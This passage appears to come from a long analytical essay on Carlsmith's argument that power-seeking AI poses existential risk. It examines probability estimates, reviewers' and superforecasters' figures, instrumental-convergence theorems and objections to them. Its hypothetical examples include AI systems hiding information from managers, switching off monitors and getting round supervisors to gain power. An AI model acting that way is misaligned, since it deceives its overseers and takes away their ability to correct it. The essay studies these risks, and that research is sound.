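- Dangerous ones, once deployed, disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20 per cent).

Carlsmith drops the incentives premise and lowers his probability for the alignment-difficulty premise from 40 to 35 per cent. He explains in a footnote that he no longer assumes strong incentives in this estimate, and that without them fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

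From these figures one can work out what he should believe about alignment difficulty when the incentives are weak. The 35 per cent has to be an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each one is:

0.35 = (0.80 × 0.40) + (0.20 × x)

The first bracket is 0.32, which leaves 0.03 for the second, so x is 0.15. He is thus committed to about 15 per cent for alignment difficulty if the incentives are weak, against 40 per cent if they are strong. (Rounding matters here. If the 35 per cent were really 36, x would be 20 per cent.)

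A more forgiving version of the earlier table assumes that the last three premises still multiply to about 25 per cent (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) when the incentives are weak. The total is then 65 per cent, times a weighted average of 40 and 15 per cent, times 25 per cent. In that average, the incentives figure is the weight on 40 per cent, and the remainder is the weight on 15 per cent.

| Incentives premise | Only futures with strong incentives | All futures |
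|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 2.4% |

The last column is probably too high, because if few people wanted APS systems, fewer would deploy them and the damage would be less likely to reach a trillion dollars. The true figure should still lie between the two columns. The bottom row shows why the incentives premise isn't a necessary condition, as agency is. If APS systems are feasible, somebody may build one even with little to gain, so the total falls to zero only if no such systems exist.

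The three-premise version gives a total that is too low to be consistent with the six-premise version. Its figures multiply to 4.6 per cent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5, while the six premises give 5.1. The shorter version covers every future that the longer one covers and some others, so its total can't be smaller. For consistency, its last figure should be at least 23 per cent instead of 20. This is a minor matter of rounding, but it means that nobody can find the risk from futures with weak incentives by subtracting one total from the other.

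### What the reviewers and superforecasters thought

Open Philanthropy collected the reviewers' opinions with a short questionnaire and planned to share the answers with Carlsmith by default. Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, gave figures that are now public, two of them anonymously. They aren't a random sample, since Open Philanthropy chose them, but their figures differ enough to show where they disagree. The last column below applies the count of halvings to each reviewer's figures.

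| Reviewer | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Own total | Incentives' share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 65% | 13% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 12% | 20% |
| Lifland | 90% | 75% | 30% | 9% |
| Nanda | 50% | 70% | 9% | 29% |
| Soares | None given | None given on the same terms | Over 77% | Unknown |
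| Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 0.00002% | 11% |
| Wallace | 80% | 30% | 2% | 5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 50% | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Anonymous 2 | 50% | None given | Under 0.001% | Unknown |

The eleven figures for incentives run from 20 to 90 per cent, with a median of 80, the same as Carlsmith's figure. The ten for alignment difficulty run from 0.1 to 80 per cent, with a median of 57.5. The highest incentives figure is 4.5 times the lowest, compared with 800 times for alignment difficulty. Without Thorstad's figures, the ratios are 1.8 and about 5, so the reviewers still disagree much less about incentives.

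Thorstad doubted the incentives premise more than anyone else did. If he became certain of it, his total would rise fivefold, from about 2 in 10 million to 1 in a million. He would still reject the argument, because he gives alignment difficulty one chance in a thousand and disempowerment one in 200. Neel Nanda's estimate would rise the most in percentage points. He finds the later premises fairly likely, so the 50 per cent he gives to incentives is one of his larger doubts, and removing it would double his total from 9 to 18 per cent.

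In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. They first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made final updates that May. The table gives the median of their final forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
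| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about all three early premises, including the two that involve agency, but their overall risk estimate was a fifth of his. Their doubt about incentives accounts for less than 2 per cent of the fall in probability implied by their six medians. Adding their doubt about timelines raises that share to about 5 per cent. They thought it quite likely that people would build strategically aware planners and then manage the risks.

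Their answers do, however, give one reason for caution about the word "agency". One AI expert in the group gave separate forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness. The group also put the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 80 per cent, but that of artificial general intelligence by then at only 40 per cent. These forecasts are consistent because the thresholds differ, but they suggest that the group didn't see the planning and awareness clauses as a serious obstacle, since a definition that included both still got twice the probability.

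### The multiple-stage fallacy

Any estimate that multiplies many probabilities together can be criticised on the grounds that the method itself makes the answer small. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. If people are unwilling to assign any step a probability above 95 per cent, their estimate for a ten-step argument cannot exceed 60 per cent (0.95^10), even if every step is practically certain.

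The complaint applies to agency because giving agency its own probability adds a stage. Critics who insist that defenders state their doubt about agency separately are asking for a method that tends to lower the total. Carlsmith tried to test this effect with a three-premise version of the argument, which gives roughly the same answer as the six-premise version. But the agreement is weak evidence, because he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately made his figures consistent. He also points out that an argument with few premises can hide how many conditions its conclusion depends on.

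Forgetting that each estimate is conditional on the earlier premises also lowers the total. Carlsmith's figures show the size of this effect for the agency premise. Someone who estimated alignment difficulty without assuming that the incentives are strong would say 35 per cent instead of 40, and the total would fall from 5.1 to 4.5 per cent. The reduction could be much larger for the later premises.

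Some reviewers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, took the worry further. His six figures multiply to about 44 per cent, but he gave his overall estimate as 65. He also questioned Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate for 2070. He argued that even a 10 per cent chance of APS systems by 2035, with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if they arrive that early, would give a 5 per cent risk by 2035, so the figure for 2070 ought to be considerably higher. Carlsmith answered that he didn't accept the 50 per cent. That figure assumes APS systems exist, so the dispute was only about how well people would cope with agents, not whether there would be any.

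Soares objected that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so an argument for survival should multiply the probabilities of those things. If humanity is safe only when developers find a way to control these systems, and use it, and governments stop everyone who doesn't, then an 80 per cent chance of each gives a 51 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith's positive versions don't test this objection because they only negate his premises one at a time, which still leaves six separate ways to be safe, any of which is enough.

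Grossi (2025) discusses the limits of such "linear" models in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on a similar argument in which catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that someone with no reason to favour success or failure should put the probability of catastrophe higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other. For example, four layers that are each as likely to fail as to hold will all fail about 6 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if they always hold or fail together.

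"People won't want agents" is one such layer, and it isn't independent of the others. By Carlsmith's figures, if it fails, the chance of alignment difficulty rises from 15 to 40 per cent, which makes the next layer much weaker. His conditional probabilities take this into account, but a critic who treated the premises as unrelated would miss it.

The superforecasters' answers also show that multiplying isn't the only source of small numbers. Their median estimate for all six premises together was 1 per cent, while their medians for the separate premises multiply to only 0.2 per cent. Each forecaster could still have been consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20 and 90 per cent, another gives them 90 and 20, and a third gives both 20. The median for each premise is 20 per cent, and these medians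 multiply to 4 per cent. But two of the three forecasters' own estimates multiply to 18 per cent, so the median for both premises together is 18 per cent.

### Catastrophe without agency

Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. One of his reasons concerns agency. He allows that systems that don't qualify as APS might also seek power.

A system could seek power without planning if its training had rewarded it for gaining access or resources in many different settings. It might then keep acquiring them in new settings. In a footnote, Carlsmith considers restating his argument in terms of how training carries over to unfamiliar situations, with less reliance on objectives and strategy. He is open to this, but thinks the argument is strongest when it rests on the expectation that something like agentic planning will develop.

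His estimate also leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, including those in which the wrong people gain power through AI. This omission matters more for the critics. Suppose nobody builds an agentic planner and all AI systems are tools. A security ministry has one program that finds weaknesses in computer networks, another that writes more persuasive messages than any human, and a third that recognises dissidents from their writing. The officials choose the targets, decide when to act and work out how to avoid being caught. None of the programs has an objective, but after some years the ministry controls the country and perhaps more.

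The ministry is not an APS system, although one could argue that agency is present because the ministry and its programs together make plans and understand power. Carlsmith counts agent-like systems that consist largely of people, such as nations and corporations, as human. Critics who make the smuggling charge also would not dispute the example's assumptions, because they doubt whether machines will have goals, and the goals in the example belong to officials.

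The case for worrying about agents depends on a contrast between agents and tools. The example also weakens this contrast, because a tool's owners may resist attempts to switch it off and may use it to gain more power.

Human direction imposes limits. Officials have to give orders, which leave traces that courts and rivals can discover. A person can direct only so many operations at once, and people fall out with each other and can be deterred or arrested. These are reasons to think that a takeover by people using AI tools would be easier to prevent than one by autonomous systems. But it may become possible sooner, since it requires only capable AI, not agentic planning.

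Eli Lifland, one of the reviewers, gave the only figures in the table that allow a rough estimate of the risk outside the argument. He put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 30 per cent from power-seeking AI and 35 to 40 per cent from AI of any kind. If he became convinced that nobody would ever build APS systems, his estimate might still be as much as 5 to 10 per cent, though some of that could come from agents that obey the wrong people. That is about one to two times Carlsmith's entire 2021 estimate.

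## Whether the same assumption returns in the definition of agentic planning

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises makes sense only if "APS system" means the same thing in all of them. Carlsmith avoids the simple charge of smuggling goals into a definition of intelligence, because he doesn't derive goals from one. But a critic can ask whether his definition of "agentic planning" already includes a disposition to seek power. If it does, the danger still follows from a definition, now that of agentic planning instead of intelligence.

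Carlsmith raises this worry himself. He argues that we should expect a system to seek power by default in a situation where it would be planning for problematic objectives, gaining power would promote those objectives, and its models put it in a position to see this. He has tried to build "something like the validity of such predictions" into his definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness. He also warns that the predictions may fail for looser versions of these concepts, and that people may rely on a weaker version at one point in their reasoning and a stronger one at another.

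### What the instrumental convergence hypothesis claims

Carlsmith's version of the hypothesis is narrower than the claim that all agents want power, and it rests on two definitions. An AI system is "fully aligned" if no input it could physically receive would lead it to behave in a misaligned way. It is "fully PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if no such input would lead it to seek power in a misaligned way. His example is a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. The system isn't fully aligned, and the people of town B may suffer badly, but it may still be fully PS-aligned if it never tries to hack into more computers or stop engineers from taking back the grid.

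The hypothesis concerns an APS system that isn't fully aligned and that sometimes misbehaves because it plans, with strategic awareness, for objectives that are themselves problematic. Carlsmith's claim is that such a system, "in general and by default", probably won't be fully PS-aligned either.

The hypothesis doesn't cover planners whose objectives are fine, and its conclusion is modest. A system fails to be fully PS-aligned if it would seek power in a misaligned way on even one possible input, however minor the result. Ben Garfinkel suggested the example of a robot policeman that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions. That robot would fit the hypothesis without threatening humanity.

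Carlsmith believes the hypothesis mainly because power helps with objectives "almost by definition". He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term, since an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one. Following Bostrom, he lists things that would give most agents more options, such as continuing to exist, keeping their present objectives, improving their own thinking, and gaining technology and resources.

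He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek, in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. The players came to control these resources even though OpenAI gave no reward for touching them. But it isn't clear that they planned. OpenAI also wasn't trying to discourage the behaviour, so the experiment is poor evidence about how hard such behaviour is to train away.

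### A planner that never considers seeking power

Carlsmith insists that the hypothesis is empirical, not conceptual. He imagines an APS version of the grid system that knows what computing power is for and what engineers can do to it. The system plans strategically to send electricity only to town A, but never considers plans that involve seeking power. This description is not contradictory, so the hypothesis could be false.

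Such a system could also exist in practice. Developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see during training, which might give a system mental habits that steer it away from such plans, even if it misbehaves in other ways. Carlsmith thinks this would be great news, but he doubts that it is easy to achieve. The system would have to perform what he calls "a delicate dance", consistently ignoring the part of its model that correctly represents how power would help while using the rest to plan.

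Garfinkel's counterexample was that people do something similar with murder, which they hardly ever consider as a way of getting what they want. Carlsmith answered that ignoring murder is a sensible policy because it doesn't usually promote people's objectives, since they object to it in itself and it has other drawbacks. He expects people to think of murder much more often when it would promote their objectives, as it might for a sociopath in a lawless place. If this is right, the grid system would be safe only as long as gaining power was of little use to it.

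The grid system also raises a problem for the definitions. An agentic planner must be close enough to a planner to justify predicting its behaviour as if it were one. If those predictions must include ones about power, the grid system isn't an agentic planner, and the hypothesis is true by definition. But Carlsmith describes the grid system as an APS system and says the hypothesis could be false.

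He can hold both views if the definition only requires a system to be predictable in general. Someone who knows only that a person loves bargains has good reason to expect her to haggle, but will be wrong if she finds haggling too embarrassing to do. Similarly, the fact that a system is an agentic planner could be a good reason to expect it to seek power when power would help, without guaranteeing that it will. How often that expectation fails would then depend on the systems people actually train.

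This defence works less well for the simplest systems that meet the definition. An agentic planner may have only short-term objectives, and Carlsmith says these give a system weaker reasons to deceive people or collect resources, because both take time to become useful. A system can therefore meet his definition fairly easily and still have little reason to seek power.

### Two senses of planning and one inflated total

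Suppose that a company uses an APS system to plan its deliveries. In a weak sense, the system plans if it uses its world model to compare routes and choose a fast one. In a strong sense, it plans if it also considers anything else that its model shows would speed up delivery. A strong planner might find that parcels would arrive sooner if the dispatcher couldn't overrule it. A weak planner may have just as much information about the dispatcher but never use it this way.

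Companies already pay for weak planning, and many systems that plan only in this sense would never form a plan to take power. Strong planning is harder to make safe, and it is less obvious that anyone needs it. The table's figures for these judgements are invented. For the other four premises it uses Carlsmith's own figures, which multiply to 16.1 per cent (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95).

| Meaning of "planning" | Incentives (invented) | Alignment difficulty (invented) | Total |
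|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in every premise | 95% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Strong in every premise | 50% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Weak for incentives, strong for alignment difficulty | 95% | 40% | 6.1% |

Each figure in the last row is reasonable for one of the two senses, but the total of 6.1 per cent is higher than either sense supports. It is even higher than the sum of the other two totals, 4.7 per cent. The chance that the argument is sound in at least one of the two senses can't exceed that sum, so 6.1 per cent doesn't measure anything. The smuggling charge applies again, because the reader accepted a weak kind of agency and the argument then relies on a strong kind.

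The weak sense gives the lowest total, even though every strong planner is also a weak one. This is because the alignment difficulty premise compares how hard it is to build safe and unsafe systems in a category, and a wider category contains more safe systems. If the premise is false for that reason, somebody could still build a strong planner and lose control of it, but the total from the six premises wouldn't include that catastrophe. The strong sense therefore gives the better estimate of the risk, as long as the reader uses it throughout.

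It is hard to tell from Carlsmith's figures whether he mixes the weak and strong senses of agentic planning. If his 80 per cent for incentives were right only for weak planning, and the figure for strong planning were 50 per cent, his total would fall from 5.1 to 3.2 per cent. The commercial evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes the two senses easy to confuse. It supports a figure of 75 to 95 per cent mainly because companies pay for coding agents, and a coding agent can be worth buying even if it never reasons about power.

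His best defence is that one ability explains both the usefulness and the danger. Advanced AI is valuable partly because it can find solutions that people wouldn't think of, and he points out that this also makes it hard to foresee how a system will satisfy a flawed objective. A system that searches widely enough to design a new drug might also notice the value of getting around its supervisors. This is a good reason to expect the two senses to go together, but it isn't proof, because a chemist can discover drugs without ever considering bribing the safety inspector.

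The 2021 reviewers' figures partly fit the suspicion that people understood the definition differently. The four who gave 80 per cent for incentives gave between 15 and 50 per cent for alignment difficulty, while the three who gave 50 or 65 per cent for incentives gave between 65 and 80 per cent for difficulty. This is what we would expect if some of them had a more demanding kind of planner in mind. But Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high figures for both premises, and Thorstad gave low figures for both, so general optimism or pessimism clearly mattered too.

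### Thorstad's gap between wanting power and taking over

Even strong planners might not want very much power. Thorstad has developed this objection in two papers. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a criticism of the informal argument. Both papers separate three claims that people often run together:

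- Goal Realization: there are things, such as power, that would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would mean the permanent and catastrophic disempowerment of humanity.

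Goal Realization is the easiest of these to defend, but Thorstad thinks the argument for AI catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He illustrates the difference with money, which would help with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he doesn't think this is only because they expect to fail.

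Carlsmith had already considered the objection that people aren't especially power-hungry. He replied that most people won't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power they seek depends on how hard it is to get and on what else they value. This is consistent with the bank example, because picking up the cheque wrongs nobody. The two philosophers therefore disagree mainly about whether AI systems will have values that hold them back as people's values do, which is the subject of the alignment difficulty premise.

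Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires. It concerns what a wide range of agents would be likely to do, whereas his high-impact failures premise concerns only some deployed systems and assumes that the earlier premises are true. (Thorstad says in a footnote that he treats the premises as unconditional.) Given the first three premises, Carlsmith's figures imply only a 26 per cent chance that power-seeking disempowers humanity. He also adds up the power that many systems take, so no single system needs to seek control of the whole world. But this reply is only partial, because someone who relies on many small seizures of power has to explain why they would add up to a permanent loss of control when people could respond to each one.

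The informal argument starts from misalignment. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but thinks this alone shows very little. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The argument works only if developers produce systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that value something else so much that it outweighs the loss. He finds no good evidence that developers will produce such systems. Simple systems do learn the wrong goal. For example, one that was trained to open chests with keys learned to collect the keys for their own sake. But he expects more capable systems with broader training to make fewer such mistakes.

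Thorstad tested a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to run trials. Thorstad gave the same objective to GPT-4o, a language model that was already outdated, and asked whether it would infect everybody. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

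Carlsmith replies that understanding an objective is different from pursuing it. He expects capable systems to understand very well what people want, because that is part of being capable. If developers trained sophisticated agents to obtain bananas in a world full of people, the agents might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever it got them bananas, while still caring only about bananas. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understands why the plan is wrong, but weaker evidence of what a planner would do if nobody had asked it a moral question and the forbidden step was the quickest way to finish the job. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved agents far more advanced than GPT-4o, so moral knowledge evidently doesn't prevent serious misbehaviour. But nothing in that attack came near an attempt to disempower humanity, and Thorstad could fairly say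 that the evidence is still well short of what the argument requires.

### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. The best-known theorem, from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, relies on a counting argument. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or enter a building and settle in any of its nine rooms. Each of these ten outcomes has a different reward. Across all possible arrangements of the rewards, the highest is in one of the rooms nine times out of ten, so for most arrangements the best policy is to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result and conjectured that the best policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

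Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the step from there to taking resources from everybody else is a conjecture. He also shows that the counting is easy to change. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of ninety connected states that the agent can't leave and where it only counts sheep. Over nine tenths of the arrangements now put the best reward in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. If so, designers can easily make agents harmless. If not, because a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in ninety ways is no better than counting them in one, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

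Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he meets an old lady and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways of shuffling those four numbers would make a crime the best choice, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one. His upbringing didn't give him random values, and he argues that training won't give an AI system random values either.

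The best answer to this comes from Carlsmith's discussion of training, and doesn't depend on randomness. Much of machine learning selects systems for how well they behave, without controlling why they behave that way. He gives a secondhand account of an evolutionary simulation by Ackley and Littman in which trees sheltered agents from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, past the age of reproduction, they starved to avoid leaving them. Training can therefore produce values that are neither random nor what its designers intended. Finding out how often it would produce values that favour taking over requires experiments, and the theorem doesn't help.

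Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an earlier theorem, about resources, in 2015. They divided the universe into regions and showed that an agent will strip a region of its resources whenever it gains more by using them elsewhere than it could possibly lose there. If the agent can lose at most 5 units of value in the region where people live, and can gain 8 by using the materials elsewhere, it will take them. Thorstad comments that this is unsurprising for an agent that cares little about people, and that the designers could simply give the human region a large weight. But in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own example, a larger weight makes the agent rearrange more of the human region to suit its preferences. Whether people would like the result depends on what the agent values there, which designers of trained systems can't set by choosing a number.

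### An agent with random goals

Christian Tarsney, another of the 2021 reviewers, defends part of the thesis with a more general proof. His *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models an agent with unknown goals by giving each final outcome a random value, drawn in a way that favours no outcome over any other. The agent always takes the path with the highest expected value. It has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or of probabilities of outcomes. The table gives his results for four precise definitions of "wider" when the agent chooses between option A and option B.

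| A gives more power than B because | Will the agent choose A? |
|---|---|
| A makes available everything that B does, and more | More likely than not |
| A extends what B makes available in every direction | Almost certainly |
| A would include everything in B, and more, if some outcomes swapped labels | At least as likely as B, but sometimes no more likely |
| A would extend B in every direction if some outcomes swapped labels | More likely than not |

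The top row is the easiest to check. Suppose B leads only to a holiday in Rome, while A leads to a choice between Rome and Oslo. An agent that prefers Oslo takes A, while one that prefers Rome finds A and B equally good and tosses a coin. If each preference is equally likely, the agent chooses A three times in four. The same result applies to staying in existence, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing.

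The results in the top two rows also avoid the Dreamland problem. Dreamland doesn't include the possibilities of the outside world, so it doesn't give more power in either of these senses, however many states it has. The results that depend on swapping labels are open to this objection, because they treat ninety ways of counting sheep as ninety different futures.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, complains that some definitions of "power" make it trivially true that power is useful. This is the same objection as before, that a definition already contains the conclusion, now applied to "power" instead of "intelligence" or "planning". Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they have consequences. An agent that gains in every direction will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to secure those gains. Free information also counts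 as power in his sense, and so, more roughly, do money and energy.

Tarsney shows that the thesis has limits as well. Some options can't be ranked by power unless one knows what the agent wants, so no general notion of power can predict which one an agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and get an equal chance of the other nine. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 25 per cent chance, with the other nine at about 8 per cent each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should rule that outcome out, which makes it certain to be satisfied instead of about 92 per cent likely. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise its chance to 25 per cent, since ruling out another outcome would raise it only to about 11.

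The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Almost any such agent would find that power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would require a large sacrifice. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little about what AI systems will do in a world of many rivals, where no agent has a good chance of gaining that much power. He also doesn't claim that seeking power means disempowering others. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to any of the others, each has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's.

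The best reply to Tarsney is that he assumes strong planning from the start, because his agent always acts on the plan with the highest expected value. The grid system that ignores power therefore can't appear in his model. Carlsmith was trying not to rely on assumptions like this. The random goals represent ignorance, but developers know something about the goals they train for, and many will train against power-seeking. Tarsney accepts that the goals of real AI systems may not be random and that alignment may not be hard. He also remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. His proof supports the hypothesis for strong planners whose goals nobody knows, so the dispute is again about how strong the planners will be and how much training can shape their goals.

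### The argument without agency

If "planning" causes so much trouble, one could try leaving it out. Carlsmith sketches how in footnote 87, crediting a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. In many complicated circumstances, the system's behaviour brings about outcomes of a certain kind.
2. We should expect this to carry over to some new circumstance.
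3. In the new circumstance, seeking power would bring about outcomes of that kind.
4. So we should expect the system to seek power there.

Suppose a system keeps a chain of pharmacies stocked, and has done so through strikes, floods and the failure of its main supplier. The managers now plan to halve its budget, which would leave shelves empty. The system could prevent this by hiding the sales figures they need to make the decision. If its success at keeping shelves stocked carries over to this situation, it will hide them. This argument doesn't use the terms "objectives", "models" or "plans", so it doesn't explicitly assume agency.

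But it has to rely heavily on step 2. Carlsmith finds this step plausible for a system that developers have optimised across enough circumstances, but weaker if they optimised the system to get results without any power-seeking they could observe. The pharmacy system might have learned never to conceal information, or to avoid concealing it only where the managers were checking, and its record so far would be the same either way. If the system is an agentic planner that understands power, we at least have a reason to expect trouble in a new situation, because it can work out that hiding the figures would help. If it isn't, our only reason is that the new situation resembles the old ones, and the first opportunity to take a great deal of power may not resemble them much.

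It is also unclear whether this version of the argument removes agency. A forest fire also brings about the same outcome in many circumstances, but nobody expects it to disable firefighters' radios. The pharmacy system is presumably different because it can find new ways to fill shelves when the old ones fail. Carlsmith suspects that this general ability may require something like agentic planning and strategic awareness. He prefers the version with agency because instrumental convergence seems to him the strongest reason to expect AI systems to seek power at all.

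The 5 per cent estimate also cannot be used for the restated argument, because Carlsmith gave his probabilities for APS systems. Without the planning condition, the timelines and incentives premises become easier to satisfy, since any system that reliably gets results would count. The alignment difficulty premise needs a new figure, probably a lower one, because many reliable systems would be harmless. Someone who raised the incentives figure to 95 per cent on these grounds but kept 40 per cent for alignment difficulty would repeat the mistake in the last row of the table of invented figures.

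## Later decompositions that divide agency into more parts

The phrase "agentic planning" covers both a delivery system that only compares routes and one that would also consider getting round its dispatcher. Leaving agency out of the argument would avoid this ambiguity but weaken the argument. The alternative is to specify what agency must include before a system would seek power, which Carlsmith did in two later essays. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) lists what an AI system would need in order to try to take over the world. A revised version, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (February 2025), covers "rogue" behaviour of any size, meaning attempts to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways.

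The 2025 essay sorts the requirements into three groups:

- Agency prerequisites concern how the system plans and whether it acts on its plans.
- Motivation prerequisites concern what it cares about, and over how long a period.
- Incentive prerequisites concern whether going rogue is its best option, given everything it cares about and everything it could do.

The last group, the incentive prerequisites, covers an AI system's own reasons for seeking power. It is easy to confuse with the incentives premise, which is about people's reasons for building APS systems.

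### The four agency prerequisites

In the 2025 essay, agentic planning is the ability to search through plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them by some criteria and carry out the chosen plan. The pharmacy system has this ability if, when a supplier fails, it can compare ordering from abroad with moving stock between branches and then do whichever looks better.

Planning-driven behaviour requires that the ability to plan actually produce the behaviour in question. Suppose a woman who can plan a journey sets out on a Saturday to visit her sister, but turns towards her office out of weekday habit. Planning didn't produce that turn, and anyone who predicted her route from her wishes and her knowledge of the roads would get it wrong. Carlsmith thinks a language model could likewise be capable of some planning without choosing its words by predicting their consequences. In 2021 he had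 pointed out that a program can write a business plan without planning anything, but the newer requirement applies even to a system that plans well at other times.

Current agents' success on long coding tasks suggests that planning drives much of their work, but it doesn't show that planning drove a particular act. An agent that switches off a monitor, for example, may only be repeating an obstacle-clearing routine that its training rewarded.

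Adequate execution coherence means that the system goes on to carry out the plan it chose. People often fail at this, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. For an AI system, the requirement matters most when gaining power would take a long time. A pharmacy system that planned to hide sales figures for a month would fail if it prioritized accurate reporting in the second week.

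Consideration of rogue options means that the system considers at least one plan for going rogue. Strategic awareness is now part of this condition but isn't enough to meet it. Carlsmith distinguishes two cases in which a system that understands power still doesn't consider going rogue. In one, the system would have rejected the plan anyway, just as most employees never think about embezzling from their company and would dismiss the idea if they did. In the other, the system would have chosen the plan if it had thought of it, like a sociopath who hasn't noticed how easy it would be to rob his elderly neighbour. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on the second case, because people would be safe only as long as a superintelligent system kept failing to think of the plan.

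The 2021 report's electrical grid system, which never considers seizing power, can now be described exactly as meeting the first three requirements but not the fourth.

### What the system wants, and whether power is worth it

The motivation conditions require the system to care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system with five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from trying to take over the world if it can't do so in that time. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for building systems that look ahead without limit, and thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. But some, such as helping a company grow over five years, seem to need longer horizons.

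He thought the AI agents of early 2025 already planned, acted on their plans, carried them out coherently and cared about outcomes, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to judge whether they considered rogue options or had long enough time horizons. The 2026 incidents haven't changed this assessment much, since investigators still can't tell what the agents understood about the people overseeing them.

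The incentive prerequisites take up most of the essay. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but would have to spend her life on the run. Her decision depends on that chance and on four attitudes: how satisfied she is with her present life (S), how much she wants the money in those circumstances (A, for ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (I, for inhibition), and how much she dreads getting caught (F). *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI would weigh these roughly as an expected value. With p for the chance of success, going rogue is then worthwhile when:

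p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

The table uses invented values, with A at 100, F at 60 and S at 20.

| Chance of success | Inhibition | Value of stealing | Does she steal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 5 | No |
| 90% | 30 | 57 | Yes |
| 90% | 90 | 3 | No |

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for AI catastrophe assume a system so powerful that p is close to 1. Such a system would also have so many routes to power that it could find one its inhibitions don't forbid, so almost any ambition would be enough. If takeover is difficult, or possible only by a few routes, the other factors start to matter. In a footnote he calls his own 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting this and names Garfinkel and Thorstad among those who had raised similar objections. Thorstad's point that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it is, in these terms, a claim about inhibition.

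Carlsmith now separates doubts that were spread across several premises in his 2021 scheme. He expects that people will by default build systems that meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or conditions close to them. He thinks the case for the incentive prerequisites is much less clear, even for superintelligent agents.

### Agency as a matter of degree

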